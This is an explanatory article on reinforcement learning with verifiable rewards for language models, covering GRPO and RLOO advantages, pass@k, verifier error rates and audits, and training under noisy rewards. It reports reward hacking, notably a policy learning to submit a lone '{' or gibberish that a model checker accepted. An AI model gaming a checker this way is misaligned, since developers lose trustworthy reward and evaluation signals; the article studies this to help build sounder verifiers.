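# Verifiable, Partial-Credit and Preference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

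## How a model is trained on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks where a program can check the answers, usually mathematics problems with a known final answer or programming problems with a set of tests. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Developers apply the method to a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the rest of the industry soon followed.

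A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The model is called the *policy* when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A program called the *verifier* marks each answer and returns a number called the *reward*.

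The check can be very simple. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the addition and puts its final answer in a box. A pattern-matching rule then extracts the boxed number, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77. When the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the model's code on known inputs (the tenth number must be 55) and gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. Neither check evaluates the reasoning that led to the answer.

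### One training step

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. The software picks a batch of prompts, and the current policy samples several answers to each. Each answer is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for 512 answers per step. The verifier scores the answers, the software converts the scores into an update, and the updated policy generates the next batch of answers. The wrong answers are therefore the model's own recent mistakes, and nobody has to collect them in advance.

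The aim of the update is to raise the average reward, J(θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. The software cannot differentiate through the verifier, which just returns a number. But the average reward is a sum, over all possible answers, of probability times reward, and only the probabilities depend on the weights. The derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. With that substitution the slope of the average reward is itself an average, which the software can estimate from samples:

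∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y a sampled answer, r its reward, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that the policy assigns to y. The second factor of this expression, which as a whole is called the *policy gradient*, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The reward scales the move, and a negative reward reverses it.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer. The update for a wrong answer is multiplied by zero, so the answer loses probability only because right answers gain some. In practice, nearly everyone subtracts a *baseline*, b, from the reward, and the difference, r − b, is called the *advantage*. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reason, which is to reduce noise. A well-chosen baseline makes the estimate from a small sample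 much steadier. A baseline that does not depend on the answer also leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so a constant push on all of them cancels out.

Subtracting the baseline also turns wrong answers into negative samples. With a baseline of 0.25, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25, although the verifier still gives it a reward of 0. Some papers, such as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), instead use rewards of +1 and −1, so a wrong answer has a negative reward from the start.

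### Setting the baseline from the group

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), obtains its baseline from a second model, often about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that model. It takes the mean reward of the group as the baseline and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

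Suppose the policy samples 8 answers to a problem and 2 are correct, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The weights of the two right answers add up to +3.46, which balances the total of −3.46 for the six wrong ones.

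The formula simplifies when the reward is pass or fail. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage of a right answer as √(wrong/right) and that of a wrong answer as −√(right/wrong), where "right" and "wrong" are the counts in the group. The paper uses rewards of +1 and −1, but 1 and 0 would give the same result, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference in scale or starting point.

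REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers in its group and does not divide by anything:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other G − 1 answers)

G is the size of the group. In the same example, a right answer is compared with the seven other answers, one of which is right, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. For a wrong answer, two of the other seven are right, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. The table shows the advantages under both methods for several groups of eight.

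| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | RLOO, right | RLOO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Within any one row, the two methods' weights differ only in scale, but the difference in scale changes from row to row. When the number of right answers falls from four to one, the weight of a right answer grows by a factor of 2.65 under GRPO and 1.75 under RLOO. It grows more under GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Lambert's textbook notes that without this division, GRPO equals RLOO up to a constant factor of G/(G − 1).

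Whether the extra emphasis on rare correct answers helps seems to depend on the task. A lone correct answer to a hard problem may be the most useful sample in the batch, or it may be a lucky guess, which worries Wang and colleagues. They changed GRPO's weights so that a correct answer counts the same however rare it is. A half-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% with GRPO. They got this result with one small model, and another variant of GRPO came within half a point of it.

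The last part of the step changes token probabilities. Both methods apply an answer's advantage to every token in it. A positive advantage raises the probability of each token at the point where it occurred, a negative one lowers it, and the probabilities of the other tokens the model could have written there change to compensate. This is crude because, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, when a solution sets up the problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last step, its correct steps are penalized too.

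Two mechanisms often limit how far training moves the policy. Clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO, stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance within one batch. A KL penalty (after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ) pulls the policy back toward a frozen reference copy, usually the model before this training. Many recent RLVR recipes omit the KL penalty.

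### Groups without an update

Every advantage is zero in the first and last rows of the table, because each reward equals the mean when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. Strictly, the GRPO formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. RLOO gives zero without a special rule. So under either method, a wrong answer is not a negative example when the rest of its group is also wrong. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, all eight wrong answers would be negative examples, and the update would make all eight less likely.

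Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong are common when a problem is very easy or very hard for the policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when p is 0.5, 10% when p is 0.25, and 92% when p is 0.01. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the limiting case with 190 problems that a small mathematics model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the remaining update.

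The answers in a uniform group take as much computation to generate as any others. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups. Another approach is to predict which prompts the policy will solve about half the time and train on those. Singh and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another, for the same number of generated tokens. Choosing at random from the same candidate prompts did not produce this gain. However, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of the method's accuracy, so the wasted computation may matter little.

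### Measuring the result: pass@k and entropy

One measure of success is how often a single answer is right. Another is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training can raise single-answer accuracy without raising pass@k. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but left pass@k unchanged.

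Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Sample n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. With 8 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, it is 15/70, so the estimate is 0.79. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.25 and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 0.68. The shortcut is too low on average, and the formula above is unbiased. The gap between small and large k can be wide: the code model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

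Pass@1 reflects how reliably the model produces a right answer. Pass@k at large k also depends on how varied the answers are, since repeating a wrong answer a hundred times is no better than giving it once. *Entropy* measures variety at the level of tokens. For a next-token distribution with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p, which researchers average over many positions in the text. Using natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Zhu and colleagues tracked entropy during training to separate the effects of right and wrong answers.

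### Where the method came from

RLVR descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the policy then trains to raise that score. RLHF suits requests with no definitive right answer, such as "explain opportunity cost". RLVR keeps the last stage but replaces the reward model with a verifier. One reason is to avoid *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks. A score of zero from a verifier means the answer is wrong, but a zero from a reward model has no meaning of its own, because the usual loss for training one depends only on the difference between two scores.

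*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, but its rewards came from a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. It used PPO to train on about 30,000 prompts, covering school and competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, and gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with rule-based rewards at large scale. Training raised the score of its first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without using human-written solutions.

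### What "verifiable" takes for granted

*Tulu 3* and Zhu and colleagues both describe the verifier as deterministic, meaning that it gives the same answer the same verdict every time, though that verdict may be wrong. Comparing a number with a stored number is repeatable, but the verdicts of a language model acting as judge often are not. When DeepSeek-AI used a language model to compare answers for its general-purpose training data, it ran each comparison four times, randomized the order of the two answers, and averaged the results.

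A verifier can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. The default verifier of Singh and colleagues looks for a boxed answer and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the text, so it can accept an unfinished solution whose last number happens to match. Models trained against it gradually stopped boxing their answers. Even a faultless comparison checks only the final answer, so a blind guess on a four-option question earns the full reward a quarter of the time. The error rates of real verifiers have to be measured, and they vary a good deal with the task.

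The remaining assumption, that the verdict is all-or-nothing, is more the designer's choice than a property of the task. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare two rewards based on the same tests. One gives 1 only to a program that passes all of them, and the other gives the fraction passed, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0 under the first and 0.9 under the second. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was not strictly pass-or-fail, because it added a bonus for correct formatting to the score for correctness. The GRPO formula works on any set of numbers, but once rewards can fall between failure and success, a negative advantage means only that an answer scored below its group's average. Even a program that passes nine tests out of ten can receive a negative advantage.

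## Deciding whether a task's answers can be checked by a program

Whether a task suits RLVR depends on how often the verifier is wrong and in which direction. A program's ability to score the task is little evidence that it is suitable, because a verifier always returns a verdict, right or wrong. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. When other answers in the group are accepted, a false negative gets a negative advantage, so the update makes a right answer less likely.

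The training reward cannot reveal a verifier's errors, because the verifier produces that reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers can observe during training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts. Someone has to compare a sample of the verifier's verdicts with an independent judgement, preferably before training starts.

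### What each kind of check establishes

A mathematics verifier extracts the final answer from a response, normalizes it and compares it with a stored reference. A match means that the two are equal under the program's rules. The program doesn't check the reasoning or whether the reference is correct. Its rules can also reject a correct answer. In one problem from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the reference for an angle is π/4, and the rule rejects the model's answer of 45°. Other rules accept wrong answers. One checker audited in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000.

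Passing unit tests shows only that a program behaves as expected on the inputs the tests cover. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from public software projects. The model sees a written issue and the code, and its reward depends on hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix. In one task, a correct fix fails unless it uses a specific private method and flag that the issue doesn't mention. In another, a patch to a function in the data library pandas passes every test but ignores one of the function's arguments.

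Both errors were common. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejects some correct fix. In a set of tasks that had survived this first check, 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong, and the models doing the audit could not agree that a further 37% were right. A task usually enters a collection like SWE-Gym after the developers' fix is confirmed to pass and the original code to fail. This proves that a model can earn the reward, but other correct fixes may still fail. This happens less in competitive programming because the problem statement specifies exactly which outputs are correct.

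With formal proofs, the model writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. This is the only one of these checks that covers the reasoning. However, it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which someone had to translate from the original problem. If the translation accidentally assumes something impossible, such as a real number whose square is negative, any conclusion follows and a trivial proof compiles. If it drops a needed condition, the statement may be false, in which case a correct solution to the original problem can never earn the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including both kinds of mistranslation.

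Format constraints are the easiest to check. A few lines of code can almost always correctly determine whether a response contains a boxed expression or stays under 200 words, but this doesn't check the content. Errors appear when format is used as a proxy for something else. For example, a rule that requires only a box accepts an empty one, and a parser that reads only boxes gives zero to a correct answer written outside one.

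Gupta and Joshi conclude that answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and that unit tests err mostly by accepting incorrect code. The first claim holds up well. The second is more true of short, self-contained programming problems than of repository tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found that more than half the tasks had a test that was too strict.

### How often rules reject correct answers

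Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers that open-source projects were using in 2025. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected 8,000 model answers, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. To check GPT-4o's judgments, two people labelled 1,000 examples from these sets and a general-science set, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The table shows the share of correct answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that each verifier rejected.

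| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (mostly string matching) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The precision of these rules, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 98% everywhere. The simplest of the three missed an average of 14% of correct answers on the mathematics sets, which is the figure widely quoted from this study. The other two missed about 7%.

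Rule-based checkers miss a larger share of correct answers as models improve. Math-Verify recognized 92% of the correct answers from the two strongest models tested, a smaller share than from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems that only strong models can solve, whose answers tend to be complicated and can take many forms. For example, the rule rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 when the reference answer was the equivalent "n choose 4". Since training is meant to make the policy stronger, an error rate measured at the start may be too low by the end.

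Later studies also found that verifiers reject correct answers. On MATH-500, a standard test set, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Another examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. The first figure is a false-negative rate, which is a share of correct answers, while the second is a share of rejections. Papers sometimes confuse the two. The false-negative rate implied by the second figure depends on how many answers the verifier accepts. If it never accepts a wrong answer, the rate is 9% when it accepts 80% of all answers and 37% when it accepts 40%.

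### Which forms of an answer fail

Xin's September 2026 audit breaks verifier errors down by type, so developers can see what to fix, which an average doesn't show. The method needs no human labels. It rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, such as turning 1/2 into 0.5, and has the verifier compare the rewrite with the original. Any rejection is a proven false negative. The method also makes changes that do alter the meaning, such as adding one to a number, and if the verifier accepts the result, that is a proven false positive. Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers.

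The table shows the share of equivalent rewrites that three of the checkers rejected. An asterisk marks a form outside the checker's stated scope, and a dash means the paper lists no rate.

| Change to a correct answer | Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | Math-Verify, plain mode | String normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace or punctuation | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Math-mode markers | – | 48.8% | 2.1% |
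| Set or interval notation | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |
| Square-root notation | 0.2% | 31.4%* | 35.1% |
| Fraction or decimal | – | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| Bracket commands | 18.7% | 87.1%* | – |
| Unreduced fraction | 0.0% | 100%* | 100%* |

LaTeX is the markup language that models use for formulas. Surprisingly, whitespace and punctuation (the first row) caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX mode, whereas earlier accounts had blamed the difficulty of parsing mathematics. A full stop after \frac{1}{2} was enough to make both modes reject it. A developer can fix many of these failures in an afternoon by cleaning the strings.

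Overall, the share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% for Math-Verify's plain mode to 95.2% for the string normalizer. These totals exclude the forms that each checker does not claim to handle. Including those forms lowers the rates to about 42% and 87%, respectively.

The fourth checker tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. It never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. Training code often scores a crash as zero, which gives the policy the same reward as a rejection. Because of its 0.01% tolerance, the checker rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. This pattern is repeatable but easy to miss in an average.

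These percentages do not estimate the error rate in training, because Xin trained no models and real models add stray full stops less often than Xin's program does. The audit is most useful as a list of things to test in one's own setup, since two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites.

### Model checkers and hybrids

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so it can accept correct answers that a rule would miss. Huang and colleagues mostly used a hybrid in which the model checks only what the rule rejects. On the Skywork-OR1 problems, adding a small model built for checking answers cut the share of correct answers rejected from 12% to 2%, while precision fell by less than one percentage point. The hybrid also did better than the small models alone, whose reasoning sometimes led them to reject easy matches.

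The gain carried over to training at first. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Math-Verify averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with a hybrid that added an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the average to 57.3% and took about a quarter longer. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller model to check answers better. Among the correct answers that the rule had rejected, it now recognized 62%, up from 49%, and its precision also rose.

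The checker did worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the policy's answers later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or long gibberish, which the checker accepted. The best result from that run was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rule alone. On general science, training with the same checker left the policy scoring slightly lower than before training.

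A checker that wrongly accepts a single bracket as an answer can still score well on a fixed test set, because the set contains sincere attempts at problems and hardly any of them consist of a single bracket. During training, however, the policy produces thousands of answers per step, and training reinforces any that earn a reward. Adding a rule-based check before the model does not help, because the rule correctly rejects "{" but the hybrid then passes it to the model, which can accept it.

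Huang and colleagues tested a range of model checkers with 13 kinds of junk answer. One small mathematics model accepted 78% of the answers that contained an explanation in place of a solution. Discriminative checkers, which give a verdict directly, did far better than those that first write out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a misleading answer can steer the written reasoning. The larger of the two discriminative checkers accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of junk, and in a training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The training result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because it comes from one run with one checker.

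The off-the-shelf model from the successful hybrid also accepted 24% of empty symbols, although no policy exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the exploit. If so, a training run in which a small policy finds no exploit is weak evidence that a stronger one would find none either.

Later work mostly supports these findings. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model checking MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. In another, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time. One reward model had the opposite problem, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39% of correct ones. Later work also found modest gains from hybrids. TinyV, which consults a small model only after the rule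 rejects an answer, added 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step. However, a checker that is much more accurate on fixed data can still be only slightly better as a reward. xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier but improved on it by only 0.8 points as a reward.

### Lenient and strict parsers

Before a program can compare an answer, it has to find it in the text. A lenient parser can find correct answers that ignore the requested format, but Singh and colleagues found that this leniency has a drawback. Their default parser fell back on the last number in the response. They scored each model with both this parser and a strict one that reads only boxed answers, and counted a model as having drifted when the two accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

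Most runs did not drift. Drift happened mainly in long runs or with a high learning rate, and in the worst study it affected 49 of 408 evaluations. But it could be extreme. One run ended with an accuracy of 81.4% under the lenient parser and 0.4% under the strict one. The model could still solve the problems, but the reward gave it no incentive to box its answers, and it had almost entirely stopped doing so.

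Singh and colleagues then retrained the affected configurations with the strict parser as the reward, and none of 2,196 evaluations drifted. Accuracy did not fall, even when they measured it with the lenient parser. It rose by 0.8 points on a 4-billion-parameter model, well within the noise, and by 2.3 points on a smaller model trained for longer.

A strict parser intentionally gives zero to a correct answer without a box. These false negatives do little harm, because the prompt can state the format and the model can learn to follow it. The SWE-Gym test that depends on an unnamed private method is different, because nothing in the model's input specifies what to write. This suggests that a checker should be strict only about requirements stated in the prompt.

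### An audit before training

The answers used to audit a verifier should come from the model about to enter training, on the prompts it will train on. Public benchmarks of verifiers use other models' answers, and error rates depend heavily on which model wrote the answer. A first check can be quick. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a manual review of a small set of solutions that immediately ruled out two of five verifiers, one because it turned a² into a and the other because it sometimes stalled. Running the verifier twice on the same answers will also show whether its verdicts are repeatable.

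To estimate the error rates, draw one random sample from the accepted answers and another from the rejected ones, and have someone label them without seeing the verdicts. Let *a* be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, *w* the share of sampled acceptances that are wrong, and *c* the share of sampled rejections that are correct. Then

false-negative rate = (1 − a)c / [(1 − a)c + a(1 − w)]

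false-positive rate = aw / [aw + (1 − a)(1 − c)]

Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of answers, and a reviewer checks 200 acceptances and 200 rejections. Two of the acceptances are wrong and 30 of the rejections are correct, so w is 0.01 and c is 0.15. The false-negative rate is 0.09/0.486, or 19%, and the false-positive rate is 0.004/0.514, or 0.8%. Samples of this size estimate the false-negative rate well enough, but the false-positive rate only roughly. With two wrong acceptances in 200, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%, and with none it could still be as high as 1.5%.

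The sample of rejections should include problems that the model never solves, because the cause may be a faulty test rather than difficulty. In one SWE-Gym sample, Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the never-solved tasks, compared with 20% of those solved sometimes. Discarding the never-solved tasks does not remove the problem, since the flawed tasks that remained still supplied about a fifth of the groups that produced an update. Training on audited tasks instead of the originals raised scores on two held-out benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

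A random sample will miss errors that are rare now but that the policy could learn to trigger, so the audit also needs answers designed to make the checker fail. For mathematics, Xin's rewrites and off-by-one numbers are easy to generate. The audit should count crashes separately from rejections. If the checker is itself a language model, the audit should also test it on empty answers, single symbols, gibberish and confident claims to be correct.

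For coding tasks, Zhang and colleagues count an error only if they can reproduce it by running code. When a language model flags a test as too strict, it writes an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs in the suspect detail, and the error counts only if the tests reject that fix. To show that a patch is wrong, the model writes a script that gives the same result on the original code and the developers' fix but a different result on the patch. Deciding whether an alternative fix is reasonable still takes judgement, and two human reviewers both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 suspect test conditions. A repair can be as simple as adding one sentence to the issue, which raised successes on one task from zero to seven out of eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit.

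Adding tests to catch wrong programs can also cause correct ones to fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes this problem with generated tests that exposed wrong solutions but used inputs outside the problem's specification. Its remedy is to keep a set of known-correct programs and drop the tests that reject too many of them. Strengthening the weakest test suites first also makes sense. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that a quick check before training predicted fairly well which suites would go on to reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80).

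The audit has to be repeated as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A second scorer that is not used in the reward, such as GPT-4o in the study by Huang and colleagues, can give an earlier warning.

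If a rule has low rates of both errors, there is little reason to use anything else. If it rejects too many correct answers, the first thing to try is better string cleaning, then a narrower set of problems. Singh and colleagues, for instance, trained only on problems with numeric answers. A hybrid is worth using when correct answers still take too many forms for rules to cover, as in general science. Its model should preferably output a verdict directly, and it should pass the junk-answer test first.

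Using a model as the only checker makes sense only where no rule can recognize even the easy matches, and false positives need the closest monitoring in those cases. *Physics-R1* (2026) scores physics olympiad answers with both strict rules and a more lenient model judge. The two scores differ by 4.7 points, and people graded 100 problems as a further check. If the people labelling the sample cannot agree on which answers are correct, a better checker will not help, because the task has no pass-or-fail answer to check.

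## What verifier errors do to training

A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers may slow training slightly or ruin the model. The outcome depends mostly on whether a given wrong answer passes at random, only some of the time, or passes every time. Random errors are easier to analyse, and most of the reassuring results concern them.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that each verdict depends only on chance and on whether the answer is right. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, or 1 minus the false-negative rate, and FPR stands for the false-positive rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, build their theory on the difference between them:

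J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

With rewards of 1 and 0, a right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong answer earns FPR. Subtracting the same baseline from both leaves the difference at J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so in a large group

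average advantage of a right answer − average advantage of a wrong answer = J / σ

where σ = √(a(1 − a)) and *a* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.

For example, suppose that 25% of the policy's answers are right, and that the verifier accepts 90% of these and 20% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.7. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 225 right ones and 150 wrong ones. This means 40% of the rewarded answers are wrong, compared with 75% of all answers and 96% of the rejected ones. The average advantage is +1.08 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under a perfect verifier. Wrong answers therefore still get a negative advantage on average, although one in five gets a positive advantage.

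Unlike J, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong depends on how hard the problem is. If only 1% of answers are right, the same verifier still has a J of 0.7, but 96% of the answers it rewards are wrong. Most groups of eight then contain no right answer. A perfect verifier would produce no update from such a group, but this one accepts at least one of the eight wrong answers 83% of the time, and the update favours the answers it accepted. If the errors are random, these updates cancel out over many groups and only add noise.

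### Learning, drift and decline

Rad and colleagues use the advantage gap to predict how the probability of a wrong answer, p, changes during training. In their simplest version, the policy chooses between "right" and "wrong" with a single adjustable parameter, and the update is an average over infinitely many samples:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines the direction in which p moves. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is 0, p does not change systematically, and the policy drifts with sampling noise. If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and accuracy falls towards 0.

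As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the final outcome, and halving J roughly doubles the training needed. False negatives can make the slowdown worse near the end. Without them, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so ten times as much training cuts it a hundredfold. With a constant rate of false negatives, it shrinks only as 1/t. Once almost every answer is right, a perfect verifier gives nearly identical rewards, and dividing by the tiny σ magnifies the updates against the few wrong answers. False negatives keep σ large, so these updates stay small.

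Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted verdicts. Validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but the noisy runs did not catch up with the clean one in the time available. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. With a KL penalty, more training would not necessarily close such a gap, because p settles at a level above zero that depends on J.

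### Experiments with injected errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error a larger model tolerates. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result in a group with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. They then used the true test results to score the models on 90 other problems.

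| Chance of reversing a group | J | Mean score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The loss was under one point at error rates up to 20%, although the 95% confidence interval at 20% extends to a loss of 2.9 points. This fits the theory well, since reversing a group flips the sign of its advantages. If one group in ten is reversed, the average update points in the same direction and is 80% of its clean size.

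The last row is harder to explain, because with J at 0 the model's score should only have drifted from its initial 0.487. The four runs did end far apart, with a standard deviation of 0.339, but their best checkpoints averaged 0.599. Picking each run's best checkpoint inflates that average, but the reward also still contained a real signal, because J was 0 only for the tests. Plesner and colleagues gave −0.25 to any response without a code block and never corrupted this penalty. A response with a code block earned 0.5 on average whether or not the code worked, so training still favoured writing one. This alone could raise the score, since the untrained model often ran out of tokens before it finished.

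Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or harmed them. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. One explanation is that clipping amplified a habit the model already had, and another is that it had seen the benchmark's problems before. Either way, a rising score in a single model family is weak evidence that a reward is informative.

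Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. The table gives the best score in each run.

| False-negative rate | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
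| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

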